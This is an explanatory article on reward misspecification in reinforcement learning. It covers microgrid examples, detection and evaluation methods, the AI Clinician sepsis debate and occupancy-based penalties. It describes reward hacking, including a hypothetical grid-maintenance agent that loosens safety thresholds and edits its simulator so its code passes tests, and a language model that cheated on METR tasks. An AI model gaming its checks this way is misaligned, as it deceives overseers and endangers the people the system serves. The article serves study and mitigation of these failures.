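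The same geometry may also explain sudden shifts, because the best point for a reward is usually a corner. In a problem with two states and two actions, Karwowski and colleagues gradually turned the proxy away from the true reward. The optimal policy didn't change until the angle passed a critical value, and then it jumped to another corner. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the reward stayed fixed while the network grew, so the cause can't be quite the same. A larger network may have found or represented a corner that a smaller one couldn't, though neither study tested this.

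### What happens with a nearly perfect optimiser?

Most known examples of reward hacking do little damage, and a designer can usually correct the reward afterwards. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that this will change if agents become capable enough. They imagine a software agent that maintains the code for a power grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout, and it edits the simulator so that the code still passes the tests.

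A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there may be too many others to list in advance. The paper turns this problem into a theorem about information, which starts from two reference levels. The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designer wants. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and does no harm. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is what the designer gets when a perfect optimiser pursues the best reward function that contains no information about the designer's wishes. The theory assumes that the primordial value is much worse than the contemporary value, because the agent rearranges the world to suit an arbitrary goal. A catastrophe is any result below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two.

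For the agent to stay above the threshold, the proxy $\hat r$ has to contain at least this much information about the true reward $r^*$:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\Big).$$

Here $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the chance that a capable agent can bring about a particular outcome, maximized over outcomes. $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two biased coins differ, where one lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and the other with probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

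The two factors multiply because the designer has to specify many safe outcomes in case some are impossible to achieve. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, specifying a safe one takes about 10 bits. If only one in a thousand is achievable, the designer has to specify about a thousand safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one. At 10 bits each, that takes about 10,000 bits.

Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how alarming the bound is. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ at one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger numbers. They count an entire record of future observations as one outcome, so specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and they suggest that a designer might need millions or billions of them.

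The result also relies on strong assumptions. The designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about the environment and never revises it. The reward depends only on outcomes, not on the actions that led to them. The agent knows the environment and optimises perfectly. Most importantly, knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes with equal value, but the groups must still be independent of one another.

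The microgrid doesn't fit that last assumption. An operator's value for an hour without power is a good guide to their value for two hours, and a few exchange rates are enough to value a vast number of possible years. An untrained controller can also do harm when it already controls a village's electricity. The theorem is therefore most relevant to agents with far more freedom than a microgrid controller, which makes two decisions a minute. Even for those agents, Marklund and colleagues show that limited optimisation of some proxy can beat the contemporary value, although their proof gives no method for finding that proxy. Methods that keep an agent close to a base policy also rely on limiting optimisation.

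### How chance and adaptation mislead

A policy can also fail its purpose even when the reward is exactly right. Training and testing use a finite number of simulated days, so the agent and its designers have only the average return over those days, which is a proxy for the expected return.

Selecting the best of several policies by test score widens the gap between that score and real performance. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each burn 800 litres of fuel a day. If each test result has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 litres, the best of the 20 will appear to burn about 781 litres on average, and the team will report a saving of about 19 litres that doesn't exist.

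The problem is worse when some policies save fuel by risking blackouts. Suppose ten candidates burn less fuel than the rest but have a 1% chance of a blackout each day, and the team tests every candidate on 100 days. Each risky policy has a 37% chance of finishing the test without a blackout, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will. If the team picks the policy with the lowest fuel use among those that had no blackouts, it will almost certainly pick a risky one that was lucky. Training more candidates makes this more likely, because each one may be another risky policy that passes by luck.

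Rare harms can also be missing from training. Nekoei and colleagues trained their microgrid agents for 100,000 simulated minutes, or about 69 days. In a similar microgrid, a fault might black out the village twice a year unless a spare generator is running. If the operator, as before, considers one blackout as bad as burning a year's fuel in the spare, the spare should stay on, because it prevents losses worth twice the fuel it burns. But if the fault is equally likely on any day, there is a 68% chance that it never occurs in 69 days of training. In that case, running the spare only uses fuel during training, so the agent learns to turn it off. Raising the penalty for blackouts wouldn't help, since the agent would never receive it.

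An agent's own success can cause a third problem, because people and other systems adapt to it. Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), in *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, call this *exogenous feedback*. Their main example is a news recommender trained to attract clicks. The training treats the supply of articles as fixed, but editors notice which headlines the system promotes and start to write clickbait. Clicks may have been a fair sign of interest when the designer chose them, but they become a worse one as the editors respond. A smart thermostat has similar effects. The occupants change what they wear and do, and other appliances may use more electricity in the heat. Both can change the temperature the thermostat measures.

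In the ramp example, the agent moved to situations in which the proxy no longer worked. With exogenous feedback, the proxy can stop working even if the policy stays the same, because the transition probabilities change. The microgrid model assumes that the agent can't influence demand, which is reasonable over a day. Over several years, a reliable supply might persuade households to buy freezers and electric heaters, until demand exceeds the 540 kW maximum in the training data. Lambert and colleagues note that designers find such effects hard to predict and that the reward doesn't account for them. Testing on past data can't reveal them either, because the people in those data were responding to the old policy.

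Cheating also makes the performance of language-model agents hard to measure. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its June 2026 estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depend on how it scores attempts in which the model cheated. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting them as failures may underrate it, since it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating.

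## How can a mismatch be detected before and after deployment?

An agent that hacks its reward scores well on it by definition, so an operator who watches only the score won't notice the mismatch. Detecting it requires other information about what the operator wants. Before training, this can be an expert's judgement of a few example runs. Later, it can be an operational measure that the reward leaves out, records of past operation, or experience with the live system.

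### Comparing rankings before training

The sanity checks described earlier compare a parked car with one that crashes. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* introduced, turns many such comparisons into one number. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. An expert ranks some trajectories, the designer computes the return of each one under the proposed reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

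$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

Suppose the microgrid's operator ranks four days from best to worst as A, B, C, D. The reward subtracts the litres of fuel burnt, plus $w_u$ litres for each kilowatt-hour of unserved demand.

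| Day | Fuel (litres) | Unserved (kWh) | Return at $w_u = 2$ | Return at $w_u = 10$ | Return at $w_u = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 | −900 | −900 | −900 |
| B | 1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| C | 850 | 10 | −870 | −950 | −1,010 |
| D | 600 | 100 | −800 | −1,600 | −2,200 |
| Coefficient | | | −0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

With a weight of 2, the rankings agree on only one of the six pairs, A and B, so the coefficient is $(1-5)/6 = -0.67$. With a weight of 10, they disagree only about B and C. Any weight above 15 gets a perfect score, but the operator in the earlier example valued a kilowatt-hour at 876 litres or more. A weight of 16 would therefore score perfectly on these four days despite being 55 times too low. A harder comparison, such as a year with the spare generator always running against a year with one blackout, would reveal the error.

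The expert can also rank gambles. In the paper's driving example, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is more than the return for staying parked, although most people would rank staying parked higher. This is the only one of the six pairs in the wrong order, so the coefficient is again 0.67.

The sample has to include bad behaviour so that the expert can rank it low. The paper recommends using trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In a version of the grid world where the agent gets hungry and thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200, so the ranking need not take long. A power system would probably need more trajectories, because it can fail in far more ways than a 4 × 4 grid.

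Eleven practitioners then chose between pairs of reward functions for that grid world. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. But the researchers had computed the "expert" ranking from the task's performance measure, so the coefficients came close to giving practitioners the right answer. The study shows that practitioners can use a good ranking, but it doesn't show whether an expert can supply one.

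*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) used a real person's judgements, although that person was a co-author. Eleven other practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that had to touch down on a landing pad. All eleven could see the returns of both trajectories in 15 pairs, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards from those six hit the pad in 63% of landings, compared with 20% for the other five. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Both groups still had to adjust their weights dozens of times.

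### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If someone already knows the true reward, they can compare a proxy with it directly. Subtracting one function from the other won't do, because doubling a reward or adding potential-based shaping changes its values but not its ranking of policies. *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison* (EPIC), from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), removes these differences first. For a reward that depends on a state $s$ and the next state $s'$, *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) writes the adjusted reward as

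$$C(R)(s,s') = R(s,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',S') - R(s,S') - \gamma R(S,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn at random. If we put the shaping term $\gamma\varphi(s') - \varphi(s)$ in place of $R$ and draw $S$ and $S'$ from the same distribution, every $\varphi$ cancels. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards, which ignores scale and added constants, and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

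The 2020 paper proves that the distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. In its experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well the resulting policies performed, even in new environments. *STARC* (2023) covers a wider family of distances and compares many combinations of adjustment, scaling and distance measure.

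Whether comparing two reward functions reveals a mismatch depends on the states used in the comparison. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that EPIC, a measure of distance between reward functions, requires a choice of state distribution. If that distribution contains no shortages, the distance between a reward that counts only fuel and one that also penalises shortages is zero.

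A larger obstacle is that these distances require the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues rule them out for everyday reward design for this reason, since a designer who had the true reward would train on it. Researchers can use the distances to test methods on problems where they know the true reward. An operator could use them to compare rewards written by two teams. A large distance means that at least one team has misstated the goal, but a small one may only mean that both made the same mistake.

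### Watching for the point where proxy and outcome part

Once training starts, the operator can log measures that the reward leaves out and plot them beside the proxy. In the earlier example with fuel savings and reserve power, the reserve starts to fall just where the true reward peaks, and an operator can see that drop without a formula for the true reward. Someone still has to judge whether the drop is bad, since giving up reserve would be sensible if fuel were worth more.

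Sometimes the proxy and true reward never move together. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) trained an agent on a proxy for 500 episodes, and the true reward stayed near zero throughout. The final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward. An agent trained with a constraint also scored 23 on the proxy but 2 on the true reward. This is a toy problem with only two policies, but comparing their proxy scores would not have revealed the difference in true reward.

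Analyzing the proxy's own record cannot, in general, reveal a mismatch. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for language models that learn from an automatic checker, and the same argument applies here. If a fuel log reads zero for an hour, the village may be running on wind or may have lost power. A monitor that uses only the log must respond identically in both cases, so it detects the blackout exactly as often as it raises a false alarm when the village is running on wind.

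The extra measures can mislead too, especially averages. If 49 villages have no shortages and one loses five hours of supply a day, the average is six minutes. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, similarly, a limit on a humanoid robot's error averaged over all joints and times can't catch a large failure in one place. It also describes two errors that don't shrink with more runs. One comes from the random exploration that agents do in training, which produces outcomes that the finished policy wouldn't. The other arises when all the simulated robots restart together, so that measurements repeatedly fall in the same phase of the movement. In the same way, a microgrid team that starts every episode at midnight and takes a reading every 24 hours would measure conditions only at midnight.

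A measure also stops being independent evidence if the team uses it to choose between policies, so the team should keep at least one measure out of both the reward and policy selection.

### Measuring how far the agent has moved

The correlation between a proxy and the true objective often breaks down in situations that the base policy rarely visits, so the operator can also watch for unfamiliar behaviour. The easiest way is to compare actions state by state, but this can miss large changes in outcomes. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulator, one policy's action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but it gave slightly less insulin at each step. These differences accumulated until typical glucose levels were far outside the healthy range.

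Comparing occupancy measures catches this, because they include the states that the policy reaches. They are too large to list in a realistic problem, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a *discriminator*, to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the base policy's. Its output estimates

$$d(s,a) = \log\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

If the agent spends 5% of its time in some condition and the base policy spends 1%, then $d = \log 5 \approx 1.6$. An engineer can list the pairs with the highest values of $d$ to see where to look.

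Unfamiliar behaviour can be a reward hack or a real improvement. The microgrid's base policy always keeps one generator on, so switching both off is completely unfamiliar, whether or not the wind is strong enough to make it a good idea. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in four grid worlds. It compared a safe policy, a policy that hacked the reward and one trained on the true reward, and looked for a penalty on distance from the safe policy that would rank the third highest. In many cases there was none, because any penalty heavy enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the real improvement.

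### How accurate are automatic detectors?

Pan and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark. They trained 10 to 23 policies for each of five faulty rewards. One author labelled the policies acceptable or problematic by their true reward, and the team dropped the unclear cases. Each detector was given a trusted policy, usually one with a small network, and scored the others without access to the true reward. It computed the distance (Jensen-Shannon or Hellinger) between the trusted policy's action probabilities and those of the policy being scored, in the states that the latter visited. It then summarised each run by the average or the range of these distances.

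The table gives the probability that a detector scored a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Fault | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge: speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
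| Merge: speed instead of journey time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic: no political cost | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task, and an operator couldn't have known in advance which to use. On the blocked ramp, the clearest case of reward hacking in the study, two of the three did little better than guessing.

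Pan and colleagues plot false alarms against detections but don't fix an alarm threshold, so there is no single false-alarm rate to report. They give the best achievable F-1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of problematic policies caught. For the first task it is 0.824 for all three detectors. Seven of the ten policies in that task are problematic, so flagging all ten would give the same score, with a false alarm on every acceptable policy.

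*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better figures from a larger study of 15 environments, mostly games and simulated robots. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, its six detectors together caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 78.4% of their alarms were correct. But one detector compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and another tracks their correlation. An operator who could compute the true reward every episode would need a detector less. The detection thresholds also came from cross-validation on the same labelled episodes, so the figures may not hold up in a new environment.

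The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common reward hacking is. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hacking policies and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half of 1,000 policies hack their reward, 400 of its 425 alarms are correct. If only ten do, eight of its about 58 alarms are correct.

### Evaluating a policy from old records

Testing a new policy on patients or on a live grid can do harm, but a hospital or utility usually has years of records from its existing policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate how the new policy would have done. The standard method, *importance weighting*, gives each recorded run of $H$ steps the weight

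$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that produced the records. Runs that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The average of weight times return is then correct on average, provided the old policy sometimes took every action that the new one might, and the records contain whatever influenced its choices.

Although the estimate is right on average, its variance can grow quickly as runs get longer. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one picks the first 90% of the time. Each step multiplies a run's weight by 1.8 or 0.2. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight is $0.5 \times 1.8^2 + 0.5 \times 0.2^2 = 1.64$ after one step and $1.64^H$ after $H$ steps. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives the *effective sample size*, roughly the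 number of equally weighted runs that would give the same precision. With 17,000 recorded runs, that is about 120 for ten-step runs, 17 for 14-step runs and less than one for 20-step runs, which are still far shorter than a microgrid day of 1,440 steps.

This problem appears in published evaluations. In *Smart Imitator*, a study that included sepsis treatment, the effective sample size was 37,915 for the clinicians' policy and between 80 and 1,266 for the learned policies. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) had to limit each patient's weight to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$. Many researchers use *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. This makes the estimate less variable but biases it.

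### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by a harmful response of the body to an infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if those aren't enough, add vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that doctors still debate the right balance between the two.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned from hospital records to recommend doses. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes the training data, which covered 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston in four-hour blocks. According to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), the system sorts patients into 750 states and picks the best of 25 dose combinations for each state. Its reward depended only on whether the patient was alive after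 90 days.

The published evaluation estimated a higher value for the learned policy than for the doctors' treatment. *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence* reports that the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given, and that survival was best among patients whose actual doses came closest to its recommendations. The link with survival is weaker evidence than it looks, because doctors may depart from typical doses when a patient is getting worse. The patient's condition could then explain both the unusual dose and the death.

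Jeter and colleagues published a critique of the AI Clinician in 2019, and its developers replied the same year in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). The most damaging criticism was that a policy of never giving any drugs usually scored higher than the doctors under weighted importance sampling.

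Suppose, for example, that 200 patients with mild sepsis received no drugs and 5% of them died, while 800 severe cases received drugs and 25% died. The doctors' overall death rate is 21%. Only the records of the 200 mild cases match a policy of giving no drugs, so that policy appears to cut the death rate to 5%. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warned of the same effect and declined to use such evaluations for sepsis.

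Komorowski and colleagues accept this explanation but deny that it applies to the AI Clinician. They argue that a bias towards healthy patients would lead it to recommend no treatment, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. This shows that the policy isn't an extreme case of the problem, but the evaluation could still be unsound, because a method that can rank giving no treatment above doctors' actual decisions could also favour other policies for bad reasons.

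They offer two further checks. A simulation built from their model predicted a death rate of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. But the simulation followed the doctors' policy, so its accuracy is little evidence of what would happen under different doses. They also restricted the system to fairly common treatments, and in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched its recommendation. This addresses a criticism that *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) summarises, that in the sickest patients the usual treatments have poor results, so a rare treatment with a few lucky outcomes can look best. If 20 treatments were each given to ten patients and each had a true survival rate of 50%, the chance that at least one showed 80% survival or better would be about two in three. The restriction reduces this risk, though in the other 237 states 5% or fewer of doctors' decisions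 matched the recommendation.

Jeter and colleagues also wanted the reward to include short-term goals, such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that trials had found no difference in deaths between blood-pressure targets, and that treatments that improve such readings can worsen long-term survival. This is a good argument against rewarding the readings, because it describes a known way the proxy can fail. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps were coarse, and stressed that the system was far from ready to recommend doses to patients.

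Researchers still haven't settled the reward question. *medR* (2026) found that a reward based only on deaths gave the lowest return in both its sepsis and ventilation tasks. Survival is a noisy signal because a strong patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. The paper instead rewards improvements in physiology and uses deaths only to evaluate the result. The developers' 2019 warning applies directly to this approach. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) lists three common kinds of reward, based on survival, on organ failure and blood lactate, and on a general early-warning score.

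Evaluation also remains weak. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the field lacks a standard evaluation procedure and that earlier work often used methods that can overfit the policy and misjudge its value. When researchers tried the AI Clinician on emergency-department records, fewer than 1% of patients had complete data by the sixth hour, according to the survey *Beyond Prediction* (2025).

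The hardest problem may be information that doctors have but don't record. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) notes that doctors with better information than the system can get better results even when the evaluation ranks their policy lower. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says the assumption that there is no such hidden information is rarely true. More records of the same kind won't help, so a claim that a policy saves lives needs a prospective trial.

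### Ruling out rare violations

After deployment, the operator at last sees real outcomes, but a clean record proves less than people tend to think. If each run has a probability $p$ of a violation, the chance of $n$ clean independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

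The shielded microgrid controllers broke no rules in 100 test days. On that evidence alone, they could still break rules on as many as 3% of days, or about 11 days a year. The shield's design is a much better reason for confidence than the test result.

To show with 95% confidence that violations happen on fewer than 1 day in 10,000, the operator needs about 30,000 days without a violation, or 82 years in one village. A single violation raises the requirement to about 47,000 days. A hundred villages could supply 30,000 days in ten months, but one storm can hit many of them at once, so their days aren't independent. The count also has to start again whenever the team retrains the policy or conditions change.

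A simulator can run 30,000 days overnight, but the result applies only to the simulator. Simulating only the dangerous days is more efficient. Suppose that violations can occur only after a sudden drop in wind, and that such drops happen on 1 day in 100. Then 300 simulated days with such a drop and no violations bound the risk at 1% on those days and at 1 in 10,000 overall. The reduction in simulated days depends entirely on these two assumptions, so both need checking against real weather.

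An operator can also set an alarm for when the system stops behaving as it did in training. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (2025) built one for simulated robots and set its threshold to give false alarms 1% of the time. In a different simulator, the rate stayed at 1% on flat ground but reached 7% on rough ground. With one check an hour, a 1% rate means a false alarm about every four days, while a 7% rate means one about every 14 hours, often enough that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Such an alarm detects changes in physics, so it won't go off if the reward is wrong but the environment behaves as the designers expected.

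### Outcomes that nobody measures

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert ranking of trajectories | Bad trade-offs visible in the sample | Behaviour missing from the sample |
| Distance between rewards | Departures from a known true reward | Errors that both rewards share |
| Held-out measures | Logged outcomes that worsen or fail to improve | Local failures hidden in averages |
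| Distance from the base policy | Unfamiliar behaviour | Whether that behaviour is good, and faults of the base policy |
| Evaluation from records | Poor results where old and new policies overlap | Rare actions and unrecorded causes |
| Counting clean runs | Violations more frequent than about $3/n$ | Rarer violations and changed conditions |

All of these tests can miss an outcome that nobody records or thinks to ask about. The expert doesn't consider it when ranking trajectories, no plot includes it, and the old records don't contain it. More data makes the other estimates more precise but doesn't fill this gap.

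*Improving sepsis care with Artificial Intelligence. What would Illich say?* (Komorowski, Rincon and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the AI Clinician's lead developer, argues that for some frail or very ill patients sepsis is the natural end of life. Counting each of those deaths as a failure of treatment pushes a system towards aggressive care and ignores comfort, dignity and what the patient wanted. A policy could pass a flawless evaluation on 90-day survival and still give such patients a worse death. Detecting this requires talking to patients and their families and recording what they say so that the next evaluation can include it.

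## How can a misspecified reward be corrected or made less harmful?

An operator who catches a policy exploiting its reward can rewrite the reward and train again, but the rewritten reward may have new faults. Researchers have proposed more systematic methods. Some keep the faulty reward and limit the harm an agent can do by following it. Others try to bring the reward closer to the true objective, using a person's preferences, past behaviour or a known exploit. All need information that the reward doesn't contain, so the choice between them depends largely on what information the operator can supply.

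### Staying near a base policy

Since a proxy is most reliable in the situations that the base policy visits, an agent that improves it without straying far from them should improve the true reward too. Laidlaw and colleagues turned this idea into a guarantee. They measure how far a policy has strayed by the *χ² (chi-squared) divergence* between its occupancy measure and the base policy's:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1.$$

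The divergence is zero if the two policies spend their time in the same way. Suppose the battery is less than half full 10% of the time under the base policy and 55% of the time under the new one, but both policies divide their low-battery time in the same way, and likewise the rest of their time. The divergence is then $0.45^2/0.9 + 0.55^2/0.1 - 1 = 2.25$. If the battery is less than half full 70% of the time under the new policy, the divergence is 4.

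As before, $r$ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Let $G$ be the new policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy, and let $G_{\text{true}}$ be its gain in true reward on the same kind of scale. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ \ge\ \frac{G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

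With $r = 0.8$, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation at a divergence of 2.25 is certain to raise the true reward by at least $(1 - 0.6 \times 1.5)/0.8 = 0.125$ standard deviations. If one standard deviation of the true reward is equivalent to 20 litres of fuel an hour, the gain is at least 2.5 litres an hour. At a divergence of 4, the bound is $(1 - 0.6 \times 2)/0.8 = -0.25$, so the policy may still be an improvement, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one. For this proxy gain, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the divergence is below about 2.8.

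The theorem applies only if the base policy sometimes visits every state and action that the new policy does. The microgrid's industrial rule never switches off both generators, so a new policy that does has infinite divergence from it and loses the guarantee, even on a windy night.

An agent can't maximise the left-hand side, because it doesn't receive the true reward, but it can maximise the part of the right-hand side that depends on its policy. If $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the standard deviation of the proxy $\tilde R$ under the base policy, this amounts to

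$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

A proxy that correlates more closely with the true reward needs a smaller penalty. The weight is 0.6 standard deviations at $r = 0.8$, 0.31 at $r = 0.95$, and zero at $r = 1$, which can be unsafe. In the earlier village where cautious staff never lost supply, a reward that counted only fuel correlated perfectly with the true one. The formula would therefore remove the penalty, and the agent could switch off the generators. The theorem remains true, because such a policy visits states the staff never did, but a penalty with zero weight would not keep the agent out of those states.

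### Why similar actions are not enough

Penalising differences in action probabilities, state by state, is simpler, but small differences can accumulate over many steps. The glucose policy described earlier gave slightly smaller doses, which added up to unhealthy glucose levels. Suppose that at each step of a random walk, the base policy raises or lowers some quantity by one unit with equal probability, while the new policy lowers it 52% of the time. After 5,760 steps, the length of a run in the glucose simulator, the new policy has lowered the quantity by 230 units on average. That is three times the standard deviation of 76 under the base policy, although the action probabilities differ by only two percentage points at each step. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a lower bound on the true reward.

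Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), uses the discriminator from the last section to estimate $d(s,a)$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy, whose reward at each step is the proxy minus a term proportional to the ratio, $e^{d}$. The more common *KL divergence* averages $d$ instead of $e^{d}$, so it penalises extremes far less. A condition that the agent visits 100 times as often as the base policy counts for 100 under χ² but only $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ under KL.

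The researchers tested both divergences in the traffic, glucose and pandemic simulators, applying each to occupancy measures and to action probabilities. The table shows the share of the attainable gain that the best version of each recovered. The attainable gain is the difference in true reward between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

| Environment | Best occupancy penalty | Best action penalty |
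|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 84% | 73% |
| Glucose | 86% | None |
| Pandemic | 21% | Under 1% |

Without a penalty, agents in all three environments did far worse than the base policy, so even a small gain over the base policy is a large improvement over training without a penalty. In the pandemic environment, the 21% came from a KL penalty, and the best χ² penalty recovered 16%. The base policy there was far from the best known behaviour, which may explain why staying near it recovered so little.

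These results are probably better than an operator would get. The researchers tried a range of penalty weights and reported the one with the highest true reward, which an operator can't do when the true reward is unknown. However, they report that occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of weights than action penalties, so a poor guess at the weight should do less harm.

The figures are also medians of five runs, which can hide one very bad run. In traffic, the KL penalty on states alone had a median true reward of −1.34 thousand but a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand. Four good runs and one that blocked the ramp completely would produce about that standard deviation.

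A penalty on distance can stop a real improvement along with the hack, as in the four grid worlds described earlier. The method therefore suits an operator who wants to refine a decent policy more than an operator who hopes to find a very different one.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

ORPO optimises one proxy and uses the penalty to limit the damage if that proxy is wrong. Liu and colleagues instead consider every reward that has the given correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

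$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R \in \mathcal{R}}\ J(\pi,R),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of such rewards, all scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy.

The inner minimum has an exact formula. Every reward in the set equals $r$ times the normalised proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The proxy part contributes $rG$ to the new policy's return. An imaginary opponent chooses the remainder and does the most harm by making it low wherever the policy spends more time than before, beyond what the proxy gain accounts for. The worst case is

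$$rG - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G^2}.$$

For the earlier policy, this is $0.8 - 0.6\sqrt{2.25 - 1} = 0.129$, slightly above the 0.125 that Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees. The table compares the two bounds for $r = 0.8$ and $G = 1$.

| Divergence χ² | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2.25 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
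| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |

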